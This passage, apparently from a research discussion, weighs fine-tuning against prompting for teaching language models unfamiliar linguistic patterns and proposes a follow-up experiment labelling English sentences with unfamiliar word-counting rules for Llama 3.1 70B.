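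The results apply most directly to a linguist working with a pattern that is new to the model, such as the grammar of an undocumented language or a private annotation scheme. If she has several hundred examples, she should expect a model to learn the pattern more reliably from fine-tuning than from prompting, and she should try several models before concluding that prompting doesn't work.

For English, a more informative experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could take the word-counting rules that Llama 3.1 70B failed to learn from ten examples, label hundreds of sentences by those rules, and use them both to prompt and to fine-tune the same model. The sentences would pair familiar words with unfamiliar rules, so the results would show how well each method works when the examples contradict what the model has already learned about English.
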